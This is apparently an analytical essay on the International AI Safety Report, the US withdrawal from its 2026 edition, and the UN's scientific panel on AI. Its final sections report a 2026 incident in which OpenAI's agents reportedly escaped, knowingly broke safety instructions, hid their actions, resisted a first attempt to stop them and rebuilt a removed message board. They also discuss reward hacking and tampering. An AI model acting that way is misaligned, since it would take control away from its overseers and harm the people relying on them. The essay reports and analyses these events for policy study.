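In early November, the administration had still not published the testing framework and was refusing to release information about it, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outsiders therefore could not compare the government's criteria with the report's findings.

It is unclear whether any US government document since January 2025 cites the report. Press accounts of the main measures do not link them to the report. Axios, for example, traces the revised testing agreements to Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A federal scientist could easily have cited the report in a technical paper without anyone noticing, but that would not amount to government approval.

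It is also unclear whether the United States has a nominee for the next edition. A new nomination would show that the US government was willing to comment on drafts again but, like Abby Warren's in 2025, would not show that it meant to back the finished report.

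## What did the report lose without the United States?

The United States' refusal to appear in the 2026 report could have weakened the report's content, authority, or usefulness to readers. The content probably suffered least, because the United States commented on drafts before refusing. American researchers and companies also kept contributing, though fewer people at American institutions wrote the text.

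### Counting the American contributors

The contributor lists in the two full editions give a rough measure of how much American expertise went into each. The count here goes by the affiliation listed beside each person's name, not by nationality. Universities, think tanks and non-profits based in the United States count as American, but the International Monetary Fund does not, although its offices are in Washington. A company counts as American if it or its owner is American, so Google DeepMind is included. The count of writers includes the lead writers and chapter leads but not Bengio.

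| Contributors | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Writers at US institutions | 14 of 30 (47%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Senior advisers at US institutions | 11 of 32 (34%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| US or US-owned companies among the industry reviewers | 8 of 14 (57%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

A few cases are debatable. The count leaves out Epoch AI, a research group whose staff work in several countries. Including it would raise the number of writers to 16 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. The count also leaves out the senior advisers from the AI Collaborative and IEEE, an engineers' association, but the same two people advised on both editions. It includes Deloitte in both years, although the 2026 list does not say which of Deloitte's national firms took part.

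The number of writers did fall. Only four of the 14 US-based writers in the UK government's 2025 edition returned for the next one, compared with nine of the other 16. The 2026 report lists two of the ten who left, Tobin South and Theodora Skeadas, as informal reviewers.

The American refusal is very unlikely to have caused the writers' departures. Bengio chooses the writers, and they worked from evidence published before December 2025, when the United States had apparently either just left the panel or was still on it. The report's narrower scope is a likelier reason. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon, who is best known for measuring how much energy language models use, left when the report stopped covering the environment. Shayne Longpre of MIT, who studies the licensing of training data, left when it stopped covering copyright. Some of the other departures are probably ordinary turnover,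 since writing a chapter takes months.

The group of senior advisers changed less. Three US-based advisers left and one joined, but the whole group shrank by a quarter, so the US-based share rose slightly. The economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley advised on both editions.

A government's position evidently does not determine whether its companies take part. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 report and stayed on for the 2026 one, which OpenAI also reviewed. That matters more than the fall in the American share of reviewers, which came from new reviewers in countries such as South Korea. China's government kept its seat on the panel, but Zhipu, the only Chinese company on the 2025 list, is missing from the 2026 one.

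### Evidence from the US government

It is harder to tell whether the report used less evidence from the US government. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues has 1,451 references, and numbers 62 to 154 include no document by NIST, US AISI or CAISI. But those 93 references are only about 6 per cent of the list, and most concern how developers build models and what the models can do. Government tests are more likely to appear in the sections on cyberattacks and weapons. There is also no matching count for the 2025 report, so the sample cannot show a decline.

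Much American evidence reaches the report without the government's help. The 93 references include papers from Stanford and MIT, technical reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three studies by METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The report can also cite anything a federal agency publishes, whether or not the United States has a nominee, and both editions use results from the government's AI Cyber Challenge.

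A nominee can also give the draft a well-informed reading. The Commerce Department has CAISI's unpublished test results and can consult people with access to secret intelligence. Its nominee could not put any of that in a public report, but could warn the writers that a sentence looked wrong or that they had overlooked a published study. The 2026 report had at least some American feedback, whatever its quality. The next edition will be the first without such feedback if the United States sends nobody to the panel.

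### Does one missing government weaken the report?

Some observers think the American absence was purely symbolic. The Chair decides the report's content, so no findings are removed when a government leaves. The other 29 countries stayed, and the British and Indian governments contributed forewords. No American official had written a foreword to the 2025 report either.

The opposing view is that a review of AI risk loses standing when the country with most of the leading developers stands aside. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If frontier models need new safeguards, American officials are better placed than those of any other country to require them, so persuading countries such as Rwanda and Switzerland does not make up for failing to persuade the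 United States.

Supporters of international work on AI tend to want American backing for it. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a series of meetings called AI Safety Connect, told Axios in September 2025 that he wanted the US government "to be more publicly supportive". No American official had spoken at his event in New York that week. Participants in a private expert discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, agreed that American engagement would improve any multilateral forum's chances of progress.

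These opinions deserve some weight, but they are mostly about forums where governments negotiate. A negotiation about common rules can fail because the largest country is absent, but Bengio could publish the 2026 report on schedule without asking the United States to agree to anything.

A government's absence can matter much more at the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a large role. They help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, although scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Oweke, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that too much government involvement damages such bodies' scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments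 can make their findings irrelevant to governments.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until the others find wording it accepts. This slows the work and can weaken the text. But a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has approved, and other countries' negotiators can quote that sentence back to it. A large emitter that leaves the IPCC no longer approves the summaries, so it can dismiss new ones more easily.

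Governments did not approve the text of Bengio's report, so they could not be held to its findings. Even in January 2025, when Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was on the panel, nobody could have told American officials that they had agreed to the section on loss of control. The United States had contributed a listed representative and some comments on drafts. By refusing to be listed, it withdrew much less than it would have by leaving a body whose text it had approved.

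American membership could even have done more harm under the IPCC's rules, which would have required governments to approve the 2026 report's summary in January. An American delegation that shared the view of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that existential risk is an "ideological" concern could have insisted on a weaker passage about loss of control. Bengio would have had to choose between American approval and the wording that his writers thought the evidence supported. Under the actual procedures, he could keep that wording and lose only the United States' name on the report.

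The symbolic view is therefore right about the text and mostly right about the report's standing abroad, but less convincing about its standing in Washington. An official citing the January 2025 report could point out that the department's own adviser had worked on it. An official citing the 2026 report has no similar defense, and a superior could reply that the government had declined to back it. The UK government also expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States no longer has anyone with that task. This loss is probably small, since neither Khan nor his successor, Abby Warren, is known to have promoted the report.

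### Who has used the 2026 report?

Governments have publicised the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues more than they have visibly acted on it. In June, for example, Australia's industry department updated its web page on the report and credited the Australian groups that contributed.

Bengio also presented the findings on 20 February, during the week of the Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, joined the discussion. Bengio told them the main new risk was AI agents that work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight. Lee Tiedrich of Duke University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, two American senior advisers to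 the report, also took part. Nelson had led the White House science office for part of 2022. Kratsios, who now runs that office, used the summit to argue against focusing on safety.

The best evidence that lawmakers have used the report is California's SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. According to the summary by Tanner and colleagues, the law's reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both a California report on frontier AI and the International AI Safety Report. But the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so its drafters can only have used an earlier edition. The United States was still a member of the panel at the time, though there is no reason to think that this influenced the state legislature.

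California's example matters because many leading developers have their headquarters there. A state law can draw on the report without federal help and apply to companies whose models the report describes. According to the same summary, New York and California have since coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and this could spread some of the report's ideas.

Participants in that discussion also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law, and that Chinese officials use them to track risks. If so, the report may have influenced regulation more in China than in the United States. However, the claim comes from anonymous speakers at a private meeting. The categories were also already in the 2025 report, so their use in China doesn't show that the 2026 report in particular had any influence.

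The evidence that the report influences companies is weaker still. Companies review drafts, which gives them a reason to read the report closely. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that was before the 2026 report, which describes those frameworks. There is no well-documented case of a company changing a model, a test or a release because of the report.

None of these examples shows a decision that depended on the 2026 report. The report is less than a year old, and laws often take longer than that to write. Even the Biden administration, which had a nominee on the panel throughout, based its guidance on American laws and directives rather than on the report. Losing American backing therefore made little difference to the report's use in federal policy.

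### The UN's scientific panel

Governments now have a second international assessment of AI, the annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It goes to all UN member states, including the United States, which voted against the panel's members in February 2026.

The UN recruited members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call in autumn 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Taking account of expertise, region, gender and government nominations, the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality. Their term runs until 11 February 2029, according to IISD.

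IISD also lists two nominations from the United States: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, who specializes in computing and language. The Trump administration may not have chosen them, and it voted against the entire list. Neither can speak for the US government as Khan probably could.

American institutions are better represented on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI than American citizens are. The biographies in its *Panel Members* show that 11 of the 40 members work for an American university or company, including a Senegalese scientist at Princeton and an Italian who is chief scientist at Salesforce. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can protect itself fully from the industry's influence.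 A critique in Tech Policy Press argued that the panel had not shown how it would stay independent of companies or states.

Governments have even less control over the UN panel than over Bengio's report. Developing countries wanted a channel for governments to guide the panel's administration, but richer countries opposed any such link, according to Oweke. UN officials provide support but do not approve the findings. The panel therefore cannot supply the political commitment that comes with the IPCC's summaries.

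Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. At least four other panel members have worked on the safety report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. The overlap makes it easier for the two projects to avoid duplicating work, but it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of scientists would be.

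The first report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI appeared on 1 July 2026 and covers much more than the safety report, including education, agriculture, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with AI's growing capabilities, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its own agents had escaped.

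### The September brief on loss of control

The UN panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports, after a lighter scientific review. It released the first on 21 September 2026, two months after Hugging Face announced the breach by OpenAI's agents and two days before the Security Council's meeting on AI risks. The brief used the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research on how agents behave.

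The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The breach did not meet the 2026 report's higher threshold, but it came much closer to meeting the UN panel's, because OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents failed.

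Bengio said in the panel's announcement that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These conditions are close to those in the safety report. He added that in the summer of 2026 "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

The UN panel's immediate lesson from the breach was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. An agent might learn to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, or to interfere with the process that awards the score, which they call reward tampering. Better network security would have made this escape harder, but it would not remove either behavior.

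In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described practices that aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. The panel argued that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. That is a practical argument for American participation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all found such incidents in their own systems, are American.

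In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the brief blamed the wrong party, because the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do. They said that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They also objected to treating the agents' written reasoning as a record of motives, as when the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. In their view, such text shows only what output is plausible given the training data and the context.

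Their point about responsibility is a good one. The panel acknowledged that the agents' behaviour followed from corporate choices about training, testing and access, though its language sometimes obscures this. But OpenAI's responsibility for the breach does not show whether its next model will behave the same way. A court could order the company to pay for the damage without learning why the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had removed it. Researchers need to find out why, even if every company accepts full liability.

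Tucker and colleagues preferred liability to technical fixes. The panel had already said that it is hard to prove what caused a failure in advanced AI, to define reasonable care, or to make one firm pay for losses larger than it can cover. Either approach would depend largely on American courts and legislators, because the companies involved are American.
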